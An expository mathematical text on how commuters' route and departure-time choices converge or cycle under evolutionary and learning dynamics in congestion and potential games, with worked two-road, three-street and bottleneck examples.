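| Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) | Picks an option from a list and switches to it with a probability proportional to how far its cost is below the population average | m·[C̄ − C_i]+ − x_i·(sum over j of [C̄ − C_j]+) |
| Smith | Picks an option from a list and, if it costs less than their own, switches with a probability proportional to the saving | (sum over j of x_j·[C_j − C_i]+) − x_i·(sum over j of [C_i − C_j]+) |

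The replicator equation came from biology, where it describes types that reproduce at different rates. Michael Smith introduced the Smith dynamic in 1984 to model drivers in road networks. It needs the least information of the three rules that do not rely on copying, because a driver compares only the costs of two options. A best responder has to know which option is cheapest. Someone following the BNN rule has to know the average cost, which Sandholm considers unrealistic unless a planner publishes it. That person may switch to an option that costs more than their current one, provided it is cheaper than average.

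Transport models often use a fifth rule, the logit dynamic, in which people choose the lowest-cost option most often but sometimes choose others. A reviser picks option i with probability proportional to exp(−C_i/η), where η measures the noise. When η is small, this is a smoothed version of best response. Its resting points differ from exact equilibria but approach them as η shrinks.

### Beckmann's function and externality symmetry

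Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten used a function in 1956 that replaces the sum in Rosenthal's potential with an integral. Let u_r be the amount of traffic on road segment r and c_r its cost function. Then

f(x) = the sum, over all segments r, of the integral of c_r(z) from z = 0 to z = u_r.

Extra traffic on route i uses every segment of that route, so the area under each segment's cost curve grows at the rate c_r(u_r). The derivative of f with respect to x_i is therefore the sum of these segment costs, which is the route's cost, C_i(x).

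Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, turned this property into a definition. A population game is a potential game if its costs are the partial derivatives of some continuously differentiable function. (Sandholm works with payoffs, so the potential there rises where this one falls.) When the costs are themselves differentiable, such a function exists exactly when

∂C_i/∂x_j = ∂C_j/∂x_i for every pair of options i and j.

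On a road network, an extra driver on route j slows route i only on the segments that the two routes share. The effect is the sum of the slopes of the cost functions on those segments, so an extra driver on route i slows route j by the same amount. This property is called externality symmetry.

The derivatives describe the effect of adding traffic, although the total is fixed at m. If we consider only moves between options, a weaker symmetry condition is enough, because people respond to differences in cost and not to its general level. With one population and two options, any continuous costs have a potential, since the state can only move along a line. The weaker condition can fail only when there are at least three options or more than one population.

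Take the two roads that the four drivers used, but let the traffic be four units of small players. If x units use road A, it costs 2x. Road B costs 2 plus its own traffic of 4 − x, which makes 6 − x. Beckmann's function is

f(x) = x² + (4 − x)²/2 + 2(4 − x) = 10 + (3/2)(x − 2)².

Its derivative, 3x − 6, is the cost of road A minus the cost of road B. The minimum is at x = 2, where both roads cost 4.

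Sandholm also proved that population potential games are the limits of finite-player potential games as the number of identical, anonymous players grows. Monderer and Shapley's result that every finite-player potential game is a congestion game does not hold in the limit, because their construction needs a number of resources that grows exponentially with the population.

### Why the potential falls

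Convergence requires only two properties of the dynamic. Positive correlation means that whenever the state is moving, the sum of C_i·dx_i/dt over all options is negative, so on balance people move to lower-cost options. Nash stationarity means that the state is at rest exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium.

By the chain rule, the potential changes at the rate

df/dt = sum over i of (∂f/∂x_i)·(dx_i/dt) = sum over i of C_i·(dx_i/dt).

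Positive correlation makes this negative unless the state is at rest, so f is a Lyapunov function. In the Smith dynamic, for example, traffic moves from option i to a lower-cost option j at the rate x_i·[C_i − C_j]+. Each unit that moves lowers the potential by C_i − C_j, so this flow reduces the potential at the rate x_i·([C_i − C_j]+)². Similar calculations for the other dynamics give the following rates, where C_min is the lowest cost. The last column gives their values when three of the four units are on road A, with road A costing 6 and road B costing 3.

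| Dynamic | Rate at which the potential falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | sum over i of x_i·(C_i − C̄)² | 6.75 |
| Best response | m·(C̄ − C_min) | 9 |
| BNN | m·(sum over i of ([C̄ − C_i]+)²) | 20.25 |
| Smith | sum over i and j of x_i·([C_i − C_j]+)² | 27 |

(The numbers do not show which rule is fastest in practice, because each dynamic has its own unit of time.)

We still need to show that a falling potential leads to equilibrium. The set of states is closed and bounded, so any path keeps returning close to at least one state, called a limit point. If the dynamic were not at rest there, then by continuity the potential would drop by at least some fixed amount on each of infinitely many visits, which is impossible because the potential is bounded below. Every limit point is therefore a resting point, and under Nash stationarity it is an equilibrium. This rules out cycles and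 chaos. If there are several connected equilibria, the argument guarantees only that the path approaches the set of equilibria.

The proof also works for commuters with many origins and destinations, if we treat each origin-destination pair as a separate population and add up over all of them. The best-response dynamic is not continuous, because everyone's target changes abruptly when another option becomes best, but a version of the theorem covers it. The logit dynamic lowers a slightly different function, f(x) + η·(sum of x_i·log x_i), so it approaches a state near equilibrium.

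If all four units in the two-road example start on road A, the traffic on A decays as 4e^(−t) under the best-response dynamic and reaches 2 at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The state then stays there, because any excess on one road would make the other road the better choice. Only a tiny fraction of the traffic moves at any instant, which avoids the overshoot that occurred when all ten drivers reconsidered overnight.

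The replicator dynamic never leaves that starting point. Road A costs 8 and road B would cost only 2, but there is nobody on road B to copy. Imitation satisfies positive correlation but not Nash stationarity, because it also rests wherever all the options in use cost the same. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) proves that, under a broad class of imitation rules, the population converges to the equilibria of the game that remains after removing the options nobody used at the start. This limitation is mild in practice because the resting points that are not equilibria are unstable, and Sandholm notes that Nash stationarity holds again if people sometimes consider unused options as well as copying others.

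When congestion raises costs, Beckmann's function is convex and every equilibrium minimizes it. Other potential games can have unstable equilibria. Suppose people choose between two messaging apps that each become more useful as more people join. If each person is too small to affect the split, an even split is an equilibrium, but it maximizes the potential, and a slight majority for one app will grow until everyone uses it. With finitely many players, the even split is not an equilibrium, because one person's switch makes the app they join the larger one. For dynamics with both properties, Sandholm proved that an isolated equilibrium is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a local minimum of the potential.

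A toll can create a potential where costs have none. Suppose each user of option i pays a toll equal to the extra cost that one more user of i imposes on everyone else, which is the sum over j of x_j·∂C_j/∂x_i. Cost plus toll is then the derivative, with respect to x_i, of the population's total cost before tolls. That total cost becomes the potential, and people lower it when they adjust selfishly. On the two roads, these tolls would move the equilibrium from x = 2 to x = 5/3 and reduce the total cost from 16 to about 15.7.

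### How fast best responses converge

A Lyapunov function alone does not determine how long convergence takes. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, derived a convergence rate for finitely many players who each choose among their options with certain probabilities. These probabilities move continuously towards a current best response, following the same equation as the best-response dynamic. In almost every potential game and from almost every starting point, the path is unique and converges to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Its distance from that equilibrium at time t is at most c·e^(−t) for some constant c. This result settled a conjecture by Christopher Harris.

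"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume, but they do exist. Suppose the four atomic drivers all start with the same probability of taking road A. While their probabilities remain equal, they move towards 4/9, where both roads have the same expected cost, and they can stay there. If their starting probabilities differ even slightly, they will typically end with two particular drivers on A and the other two on B.

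Swenson and colleagues show that, near an equilibrium in which players randomise, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by an amount of the order of the squared distance to the equilibrium, but changes along any path at a rate of at least the order of the distance. A path that converges to such an equilibrium must therefore reach it in finite time. They also show that the dynamic cannot shrink a set of starting points with positive volume to zero volume in finite time, so the set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium must have zero volume.

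All other paths eventually come close to an equilibrium in fixed choices, where each player's best response stops changing. The equation then becomes dx/dt = x* − x, and the remaining distance halves every 0.69 units of time. But the constant c can be very large if the game is close to one of the exceptional ones. The theorem concerns individual players' probabilities, not population shares. A large population can split 50:50 between two roads without anyone randomising, and the best-response dynamic can lead straight to that split.

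### Monotone costs without a potential

Costs are monotone if (y − x)·(C(y) − C(x)) ≥ 0 for all states x and y. Congestion costs that rise with traffic have this property because they are the gradient of a convex function. But monotone costs need not be symmetric. Smith and Stella Dafermos used monotonicity around 1980 to study networks where traffic on one route delays a second route more than traffic on the second delays the first.

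Suppose, for example, that three alternative streets cross one another. Traffic on street 1 gives way to street 2, street 2 gives way to street 3, and street 3 gives way to street 1. Each unit of traffic adds one minute to its own street and a minutes to the street that gives way to it:

C_1 = x_1 + a·x_2, C_2 = x_2 + a·x_3, C_3 = x_3 + a·x_1.

Traffic on street 2 delays traffic on street 1 but not vice versa, so there is no potential unless a = 0. Let z be the difference between two states. Its three components sum to zero, so the expression in the definition of monotonicity simplifies to (1 − a/2)·(z_1² + z_2² + z_3²). The costs are therefore monotone if a is at most 2. For any value of a, the only equilibrium splits traffic equally among the three streets.

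Positive correlation is no longer enough to prove convergence. At an equilibrium x*, nobody can lower their cost by switching, so (x − x*)·C(x*) ≥ 0 for every state x. Adding the monotonicity condition gives (x − x*)·C(x) ≥ 0. If the population always moved in the direction that lowers total cost fastest with costs held at C(x), it would never move further from x*. But positive correlation allows any direction within 90 degrees of that one, and some of these lead away from x*.

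Smith's proof of 1984 uses a different Lyapunov function, one that measures how much people could still save by switching:

V(x) = ½·(sum over i and j of x_i·([C_i − C_j]+)²).

V is zero only at an equilibrium, because everywhere else somebody could lower their cost by switching. Under the Smith dynamic, V changes for two reasons. First, people who switch to a lower-cost option have less to gain from each remaining alternative. Second, costs change as traffic moves. The cost changes contribute −(sum over i of (dx_i/dt)·(dC_i/dt)) to the rate of change of V. Monotonicity prevents this term from being positive, because it means that the options people join get worse relative to the options they leave. Neither effect can raise V, and V stops falling only at an equilibrium.

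Hofbauer and Sandholm found similar functions for other dynamics, but each dynamic needs a different one. With a total mass of 1, the function for BNN is half the sum of ([C̄ − C_i]+)². For best response it is C̄ − C_min, the average saving still available, and it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

These constructions require the revision protocol to be integrable. Suppose the rate at which people switch to each option depends on how far every option's cost is below the average. The protocol is integrable if these rates are the partial derivatives of a single function. BNN meets this condition because the rate of switching to an option depends only on how far that option's own cost is below the average.

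Hofbauer and Sandholm show that a population can fail to converge without integrability. In their example, people play rock-paper-scissors, which gives them the same incentives as the three streets with a = 2. In terms of the streets, people use a modified BNN rule in which they mostly ignore an attractive street if the street that gives way to it is also attractive. This rule satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity, but the population cycles forever from many starting points because the bias in people's choices consistently pushes the state outwards as it circles the equilibrium.

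A protocol that compares options in pairs needs a different condition, called impartiality. The rate of switching may depend on the saving and on the option being considered, but the current option may affect it only through the saving. Without this condition, people could leave good options faster than bad ones, and convergence can fail. Smith's rule is impartial because its switching rate depends only on the saving.

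Different values of a in the street example lead to different outcomes:

| Dynamic | a = 1/2 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response, BNN, Smith | converges to the equal split | converges to the equal split | approaches a cycle |
| Replicator | converges if all three streets are in use at the start | circles the equal split forever | spirals outwards until nearly everyone is on one street at a time |

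For the replicator dynamic, the relevant measure of distance from the equilibrium x* is the relative entropy, which for a total mass of 1 is the sum of x*_i·log(x*_i/x_i). It changes at the rate (x* − x)·C(x). When the costs are strictly monotone, as with a = 1/2, this rate is negative away from the equilibrium and the population converges. When a = 2, the rate is zero, so the population stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium by this measure. The equilibrium is then Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. The projection dynamic, in which the state moves in the feasible direction closest to −C(x), has the same weakness. According to Sandholm, whether other imitation rules converge under strictly monotone costs was still an open question as of 2015.

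The average state over a full lap of one of these circles is the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, log x_i changes at the rate C̄ − C_i. Since log x_i returns to its starting value after a lap, all three streets must have the same average cost. Costs here are linear in traffic, so the streets also have equal costs at the average state. This is an example of what Beckmann and his co-authors suggested, that equilibrium might hold only on average over time. *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I* (Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues, 2022) therefore studies both the actual path and its time average, for a wide range of learning rules in potential and monotone games with finitely many options.

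With a = 3 the costs are not monotone, and none of the four dynamics in the table converges. People may then keep using options that are never worth choosing. Sandholm describes a version of this game with a fourth option that is identical to the third except that it always costs slightly more. Under the Smith dynamic, at least 10 per cent of the population repeatedly return to it, even when the extra cost is as large as 0.31, compared with a cost of 2 for losing a round. It is never the best option, but it is often better than the one people are currently using. If the population converged to equilibrium, nobody would end up using it.

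### A continuum of options

Commuters can leave at any moment, so a natural model of departure times has infinitely many options. The state is then a distribution over an interval of time, and sums become integrals. The same calculation as before shows that the potential falls, but proving convergence from this requires more care.

An example shows that convergence is still possible. Suppose 900 commuters, treated as a continuum, may board a train at any moment in a two-hour window around 8:00. They dislike crowding and travelling early or late. If x(t) people per minute board t minutes after 8:00, each incurs a cost C(t) = |t| + x(t). Unlike cars in a queue, people who board at different moments do not affect one another. At the equilibrium, x*(t) = 30 − |t| for the half-hour on either side of 8:00, everyone's cost is 30, and nobody travels outside that hour.

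The potential is f = the integral of |t|·x(t) + x(t)²/2 over the window. Under the Smith dynamic, it falls at the rate

D = the double integral, over s and t, of x(s)·([C(s) − C(t)]+)².

Let g be the amount by which f exceeds its minimum. Because f is convex, g is at most the total saving, at current costs, from moving everyone to the equilibrium pattern. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this saving is at most the square root of T·D, where T = 120 is the window's length in minutes, so D is at least g²/T. After τ units of the dynamic's own time, g is therefore at most T/τ, which tends to zero. The integral of (x(t) − x*(t))² is at most 2g, so the boarding pattern also converges to the equilibrium.

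This proof requires the initial distribution to have a bounded density, so that crowding is finite at every moment. The Smith dynamic keeps the density bounded, because nobody switches to the moment with the highest cost and so the highest cost never rises. The best-response dynamic would not be well defined here. If one moment had the lowest cost, all revisers would choose exactly that moment, and its crowding cost would immediately become infinite. The replicator dynamic would also fail, because a moment that nobody uses at the start would remain unused.

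Analysts also have to decide when two distributions are close. If everyone switches from leaving at 7:40 to leaving at 7:41, the old and new patterns have no departure time in common, but for most purposes they are nearly the same. Sandholm credits Jörg Oechssler and Frank Riedel with showing in 2002 that the conditions for stability depend on how we define closeness.

The choice also affects the general proof with limit points. If closeness means that nearly the same number of people use each exact option, a path may have no limit points, even on a bounded interval. If small shifts in time also count as small changes, limit points always exist, but the proof then requires the potential and the dynamic to be continuous in this weaker sense. Crowding costs like those on the train are not continuous in this sense, because bunching people slightly closer together can make the density at one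 moment very large, so the example needed its own proof.

Cheung and Lahkar (2018), in *Nonatomic potential games*, extend the definition of a potential to continuous strategy sets by requiring payoffs to be the gradient of a function on the space of distributions. They prove that any distribution that maximizes this function (or minimizes the corresponding potential for costs) is a Nash equilibrium. Their main example is a market in which a continuum of firms choose how much to produce. Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy (2023), in *Equilibrium Selection via Stochastic Evolution in Continuum Potential Games*, approximate a continuous strategy set with a finite one and study noisy revisions in the finite game.

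*Mixed-strategy learning with continuous action sets* considers individual players who choose from a continuous range of actions and adjust their choice probabilities from experience. It proves convergence in potential games for a learning rule that does not require players to track one another's choices.

*Potential in Population Games* (Milchtaich, 2024) gives a more general definition of a potential, which depends only on how the potential varies along straight lines between population states. The definition requires neither partial derivatives nor a finite number of options, and it allows members of the population to differ in their options and payoffs. If costs have a potential in this sense, every local minimum of the potential is an equilibrium, and if the potential is also convex, there are no other equilibria.

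Milchtaich also does not assume a fixed equation of motion. An improvement curve is any continuous path along which people switch only to better options, with only a small fraction switching in any short time. The curve can take different directions depending on who moves first, just as finitely many players can improve in different orders. The potential falls along every such curve, and the individual savings add up to the total drop in the potential. The journal version, *Potential in population games* (2026), contains the same result about improvement curves. If the potential is bounded, this result limits how much people can save in total, but, as with the single player who never got below 1/2, it does not guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. That also requires a condition such as Nash stationarity and enough continuity for the argument about limit points.

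## Route choice in large simultaneous steps

The convergence proofs so far assume that only one player, or a tiny fraction of a population, moves at any moment. But many drivers may change routes at once after checking yesterday's travel times. If they do, they can keep missing the equilibrium, even in a congestion game that has a potential.

The four drivers can switch back and forth between their two roads forever, just as the ten drivers did when they all reconsidered overnight. With k users, road A costs 2k and road B costs k + 2. When all four are on A, each has a cost of 8 but would have a cost of 3 alone on B. When all four are on B, each has a cost of 6 but would have a cost of 2 alone on A. A 3:1 split leads to the same cycle, because all three drivers on the busier road gain by leaving it. The even split is the only one from which no driver gains by switching.

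Each driver correctly calculates the saving from switching alone. But only the first two moves away from A lower the potential, so when all four drivers move at once, two of them learn too late that they should have stayed.

### How large a step is too large

This example again has four units of small players, with x units on road A. Road A has cost 2x and road B has cost 6 − x, so the costs are equal at x = 2. Suppose that each day a share of the users of the higher-cost road switches to the other, and that this share is η times the cost difference, capped at 1.

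Let d = x − 2 be the surplus on road A. The cost difference is 3d, and 2 + d units are on the dearer road, so 3ηd(2 + d) units leave it. The same calculation works when B has the surplus, and in both cases

next day's d = d·(1 − 6η − 3η|d|).

Close to the balanced state, the last term is negligible and the surplus is multiplied by 1 − 6η each day. The surplus shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the balanced state is locally stable only for η below 1/3. While the split is close to balance, drivers correct part of the surplus each day if η is below 1/6. If η is between 1/6 and 1/3, they overshoot, but leave a smaller surplus on the other road. If η is above 1/3, they overshoot and leave a larger one.

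| η | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 2.04 | 2.01 | 2.01 | approaches 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 2.36 | 1.72 | 2.20 | approaches 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 3.80 | 0 | 4.00 | alternates between 0 and 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.10 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.59 | 2.77 | ends up alternating between 0 and 4 |

The entries are units of traffic on road A. The two rows for η = 0.25 differ only in where they start. A surplus below 2/3 shrinks to zero, but a larger one grows until all the traffic switches back and forth between the roads. Local stability therefore does not guarantee convergence from every starting point, which requires η below 1/6 in this example.

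More generally, for two roads with linear costs and equal traffic at equilibrium, let G be the number of minutes by which the cost difference would change if everyone moved off one road. The equilibrium is locally stable when η < 2/G. In the example, G is 6. If G were 60, the equilibrium would be unstable once more than one driver in thirty switched for each minute of difference.

### Multiplicative weights

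Computer scientists have studied a similar problem for a learning rule called multiplicative weights. Each player assigns a probability to every option and chooses at random according to those probabilities. After each round, the player multiplies each probability by a factor that is smaller for worse options, then rescales them all to add up to 1. With very small steps, the rule approximates the replicator dynamic.

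*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions of the rule. The linear version uses the factor 1 − εC, where C is an option's expected cost and ε sets the step size. The exponential version uses (1 − ε)^C.

Palaiopanos and co-authors proved that, in every congestion game with finitely many players, the linear version lowers the expected potential every round until the probabilities stop changing. Players may have different values of ε, provided that 1 − εC is always positive. If the resting points are isolated and every option starts with a positive probability, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a 1967 inequality by Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon, who showed that a particular way of rescaling the variables of a polynomial with no negative coefficients always increases its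 value. Palaiopanos and co-authors found that a constant minus the expected potential can be written as such a polynomial, and that the linear rule is that rescaling.

The exponential version can fail to converge even with only two players and two identical roads. In one example, the delay on each road is half the number of its users, ε is 1 − e^(−10), and both players start with the same probabilities. From almost every such start, each player's probability of taking the first road ends up alternating between about 14 and 86 per cent. The linear version converges with the same ε.

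Much of this contrast comes from step size. Near the even split, the linear rule removes almost all of a small deviation in one round, while the exponential rule reverses the deviation and makes it 50% larger. The linear rule also requires 1 − εC to stay positive, which limits how strongly players can react, and the upper limit on ε falls as costs rise.

When the roads had different costs, Palaiopanos and colleagues found a cycle of length three. By a theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, this implies cycles of every length. It also implies Li–Yorke chaos, in which there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close and then separating again. Palaiopanos and colleagues showed this only for players with identical starting probabilities, and they left open whether other starts could behave the same way.

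### Chaos as demand grows

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, removed that limitation by studying a continuum of small players, whose state is just the share x on the first road. If each road's cost is proportional to its traffic, the exponential rule gives

next day's x = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))),

where b is the equilibrium share and a is the total traffic times the sum of the two cost slopes times ln(1/(1 − ε)). The equilibrium repels nearby states once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)), which is 8 for an even split and about 9.5 for a 70:30 split. Since a grows with traffic, any fixed ε, however small, leads to instability when demand is high enough.

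Nearly every path then approaches a cycle of length two if the equilibrium split is even, but the system becomes chaotic at high enough demand if the split is uneven. For a 70:30 split, for example, Chotibut and colleagues show that the population converges when demand is low. As demand rises, it starts to alternate between two states, then cycles through four, and finally moves chaotically.

Adding a constant to a road's cost does not change the analysis, so it also applies to the example above with four units of traffic. In that example, a = 12·ln(1/(1 − ε)), and the population converges for ε up to about 0.49. With eight units of traffic, it converges only for ε up to about 0.29. The equilibrium split also becomes uneven, at 5:7, so large enough steps can produce chaos.

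A value of ε is hard to interpret without the unit of cost. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) analyses the choice between a congested road and one with a fixed travel time, and proves that multiplicative weights with a large constant step are chaotic there. In that model only the product of step size and cost matters, so doubling every delay has the same effect as doubling the step.

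Other rules behave similarly. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) studies a family of rules in which players choose the probabilities that would have minimized their total travel time over all past days plus a penalty on extreme choices. One choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights. With some others, a locally stable equilibrium coexists with a cycle or with chaos, so the outcome depends on the starting point, as it did for η = 0.25.

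Steeper cost curves make the problem worse. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) considers two identical roads whose cost is the p-th power of their traffic. The effective step is roughly ε·N^p for total traffic N, and the equilibrium becomes unstable when this exceeds 2^(p+1)/p. With p = 4, doubling the traffic multiplies the effective step by 16. The paper also cites a 2025 result that chaos can persist when groups of drivers learn at different speeds, so variety among drivers does not guarantee stability.

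These theorems do not show that real drivers react strongly enough to cause instability. Bielawski and colleagues cite experimental and econometric studies in which people's learning rates were much larger than the usual performance guarantees allow. Those studies concern games in general, and a commuter with a settled routine may respond more slowly.

### What happens to the averages

Under multiplicative weights with linear costs, the average share on each road converges to its equilibrium value, even when the daily shares are chaotic. The proof resembles the one for the circles of the replicator dynamic. Each day the rule changes log(x/(1 − x)) by −a(x − b). Chotibut and colleagues show that x eventually stays within a range that excludes both 0 and 1, so this logarithm remains bounded. The sum of the daily deviations x − b is therefore bounded too, so their average tends to zero as the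 number of days grows.

Average costs can be high even when average flows match equilibrium. If all four units of traffic switch roads every day, the average flow on each road is 2, as in equilibrium, but each traveller's cost alternates between 8 and 6, averaging 7 instead of 4. Someone who stayed on the same road would have an average cost of only 4, because that road would otherwise be empty every other day.

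For two identical roads with costs proportional to traffic, the average cost approaches twice its equilibrium value as demand grows. When costs grow as the p-th power of traffic, Piliouras and colleagues find that the ratio of average cost to equilibrium cost approaches 2^p, or 16 for p = 4. A traffic count averaged over many days could therefore match the equilibrium even if most trips were much slower than at equilibrium.

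### Shrinking steps

If drivers in the two-road example use a smaller η each day, the factor 1 − 6η − 3η|d| eventually lies between 0 and 1, and overshooting stops. But the daily values of η must have an infinite sum, because otherwise the switching can die out before the roads are balanced. Halving η every day would shrink it too fast.

This remedy can be slow. A driver's average regret is the excess of their average cost over that of the best single road in hindsight. For two roads and multiplicative weights with steps of 1/√T over T days, a standard bound on this regret is (M + 1)·√(ln 2)/√T, where M is the highest possible cost. If M is 60 minutes, the bound falls to one minute when T is about 2,600 days, or roughly ten years of commuting. Actual learning may be faster, since this is only an upper bound.

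Chotibut and colleagues also show that growing demand can cancel the effect of shrinking steps. If the step on day n is 1/√n and traffic grows in proportion to √n, the system can remain chaotic forever. At that rate, traffic doubles each time the number of days quadruples, which no city could sustain indefinitely.

### Inertia and random revision

Drivers can also avoid overshooting if only some of them respond. Suppose that each day, any of the four drivers who would gain by switching does so with probability 1/2, independently of the others. From every split other than 2:2, the chance of reaching the equilibrium the next day is 3/8, so they need 8/3 days on average. If the switching probability is 0.99, the daily chance is below 0.06 per cent. If it is 0.01, drivers rarely switch on the same day, but they need about two months on average if all four start on road A, because on most days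 nobody switches.

Inertia of this kind is certain to lead to an equilibrium eventually in every finite congestion game, but it can take an extremely long time in a large population. Suppose 2,000 drivers choose between two roads, and the travel time in minutes on each road equals its number of users. If 1,010 drivers are on one road, each of them would save time by switching, and about 505 do so when the switching probability is 1/2. Soon about two-thirds of the drivers are on one road each day, and the busier road alternates from day to day. The drivers almost never reach an even split by chance. Under the η rule, by contrast, fewer drivers switch as the time saved by switching gets smaller.

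In *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games*, Penna and Viennot (2016) derive a condition on the probability of switching. In their basic model, each player wants to make the same choice as most of their neighbours. If everyone who would gain by switching does so with a probability slightly below 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any player has, the potential falls on average in every round until the players reach an equilibrium. If the probability does not decrease as that number grows, convergence can take exponentially long. They extend the positive result to other potential games made up of pairwise interactions, but do not study road traffic.

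Random timing helps only if drivers can see the effect of earlier switches. If commuters reconsider at random moments during the evening but all use that morning's travel times, their decisions are effectively simultaneous, because nobody can respond to another's switch until the next day. Whether random timing helps therefore depends on how many people switch before new information arrives.

Forgetting may also make behaviour more predictable. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) cites studies in which this can happen under a more general learning rule.

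### Learning without regret

A stronger guarantee holds if each driver's average regret tends to zero. The travellers who switch between the roads do not meet this condition, because their average cost is 7 and would have been 4 had they stayed on one road. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step need not meet it either.

*Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2023) proves that if small players have vanishing regret and the game has a convex potential, the flow is close to equilibrium on all but a vanishing fraction of days. This is stronger than convergence of the average flow because it rules out persistent swings.

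This follows from the inequality used for the train passengers. A convex potential exceeds its minimum by at most the amount the population would save, at current costs, by switching to the equilibrium pattern. Averaged over time, this saving is at most the total average regret, so if regret goes to zero, the potential's average excess over its minimum does too.

Without convexity, having no regret does not guarantee equilibrium, as Koessler and colleagues show with a bar that is unpleasant both when empty and when full. Staying home costs 1, and going out costs |4y − 2| if a share y of the population goes. Suppose everyone stays home on one day in three and half of them go out on the other two. The average cost is 2/3, the same as for someone who goes every day, so nobody has any regret. But on the two days when half the population goes out, the other half stays home at a cost of 1 while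 going out costs 0, which is not an equilibrium.

The theorem also requires small players. Panageas and colleagues point out that with finitely many players, vanishing regret alone does not imply convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even in a congestion game. Their learning rule has vanishing regret and also comes close to equilibrium in most rounds.

### Separating step size from cost structure

The potential of the two-road population shows why small steps are safe. If the surplus on road A is d and m units leave, the potential changes by

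−3dm + (3/2)m².

The first term is what the movers would save if costs stayed as they were. The second arises because costs change as they move. The total is negative as long as m is less than 2d, and near balance m is about 6ηd, which again gives the condition η < 1/3. In any game with a smooth potential, the first term shrinks in proportion to the step and the second shrinks with its square. Away from rest, small enough steps therefore lower the potential whenever people on balance move to lower-cost options. As the step size goes to zero, the process follows the continuous-time dynamics, for which convergence is proved.

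Smaller steps do not stop a cycle that the costs themselves produce. With the three crossing streets and a = 3, the population cycles even in continuous time under the best-response, BNN and Smith dynamics, so shorter steps would only slow the cycle. Oscillation in a day-by-day simulation of departure times could come from large simultaneous steps or from the costs, and repeating the simulation with smaller steps can show which. If the oscillation persists as the step tends to zero, the cause must be the cost structure or the direction in which people switch.

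## The departure-time model and the assumptions it breaks

In a congestion game, the cost of an option depends only on how many people use it. Departure times do not meet this requirement when there is a queue, because someone who leaves at 7:40 waits behind the people who left at 7:30. Vickrey's bottleneck model describes this dependence with a few constants, so we can check directly whether the model has a potential or monotone costs, the two properties behind the convergence theorems for large populations.

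### The equilibrium of the bottleneck model

Suppose 100 commuters, all of them small players, have to cross a bridge with a capacity of s = 1 car per minute. They all want to reach work at minute 0, and the trip takes no time apart from the queue. (A constant driving time would only shift the clock.) Cars cross in the order in which they join the queue. A commuter who leaves at minute t and waits T(t) minutes arrives at t + T(t), at a cost of

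C(t) = T(t) + β × (minutes early) + γ × (minutes late).

Costs are in minutes of queueing, with β = 0.5 and γ = 2. While there is a queue, T(t) is the number of cars that have left since the queue began, divided by s, minus the time since then.

At equilibrium, the first and last commuters don't queue. The first has no one ahead, and if the last had to queue, they could leave later and still arrive at the same time. Between them, the bridge must run at full capacity, because otherwise someone could cross without waiting at a more convenient time. The rush hour therefore lasts N/s = 100 minutes, where N is the number of commuters. The first and last commuters must have the same cost, so the first arrives 80 minutes early (0.5 × 80 = 40) and the last 20 minutes late (2 × 20 = 40). In general, the first departure is at −(γ/(β + γ))·N/s, and everyone's cost is (βγ/(β + γ))·N/s.

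Everyone in between must also have a cost of 40, which determines how fast the queue grows and shrinks. For someone who will arrive early, an extra minute in the queue adds only 1 − β to the cost, because it also makes them a minute less early. Leaving a minute later with the same wait reduces the cost by β. These effects cancel if the wait grows by β/(1 − β) = 1 minute for each minute of departure time, which requires a departure rate of s/(1 − β) = 2 cars per minute. For someone who will arrive late, an extra minute in the queue adds 1 + γ to the cost, and leaving a minute later with the same wait adds γ. The wait must therefore shrink by γ/(1 + γ) = 2/3 of a minute for each minute of departure time, so the departure rate falls to s/(1 + γ) = 1/3 of a car per minute. The rate changes at minute −40, when the commuter who arrives exactly on time leaves home.

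| Leaves home | Cars already gone | Minutes in queue | Reaches work | Cost of being early or late | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −80 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 40 | 40 |
| −60 | 40 | 20 | −40 | 20 | 40 |
| −40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| −10 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The derivation requires β < 1. If a minute at the office before work were worse than a minute in the queue, early commuters would rather wait in their cars, and no finite departure rate could keep their costs equal. Satsukawa and colleagues cite Chris Hendrickson and George Kocur's remark that no stable equilibrium develops in that case.

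### Delays that run only one way

On a road network, drivers on two routes that share a segment slow each other equally. In a queue, an extra car delays only the commuters behind it, adding 1/s minutes to each one's wait until the queue clears. This raises the cost by (1 − β)/s = 0.5 for a commuter who arrives early and by (1 + γ)/s = 3 for one who arrives late. An extra car that leaves at the start of the rush hour delays 80 early commuters and 20 late ones, raising their total cost by about 100. If it left at minute −40, it would raise the others' total cost by 60, and at minute 20 it would not raise it at all.

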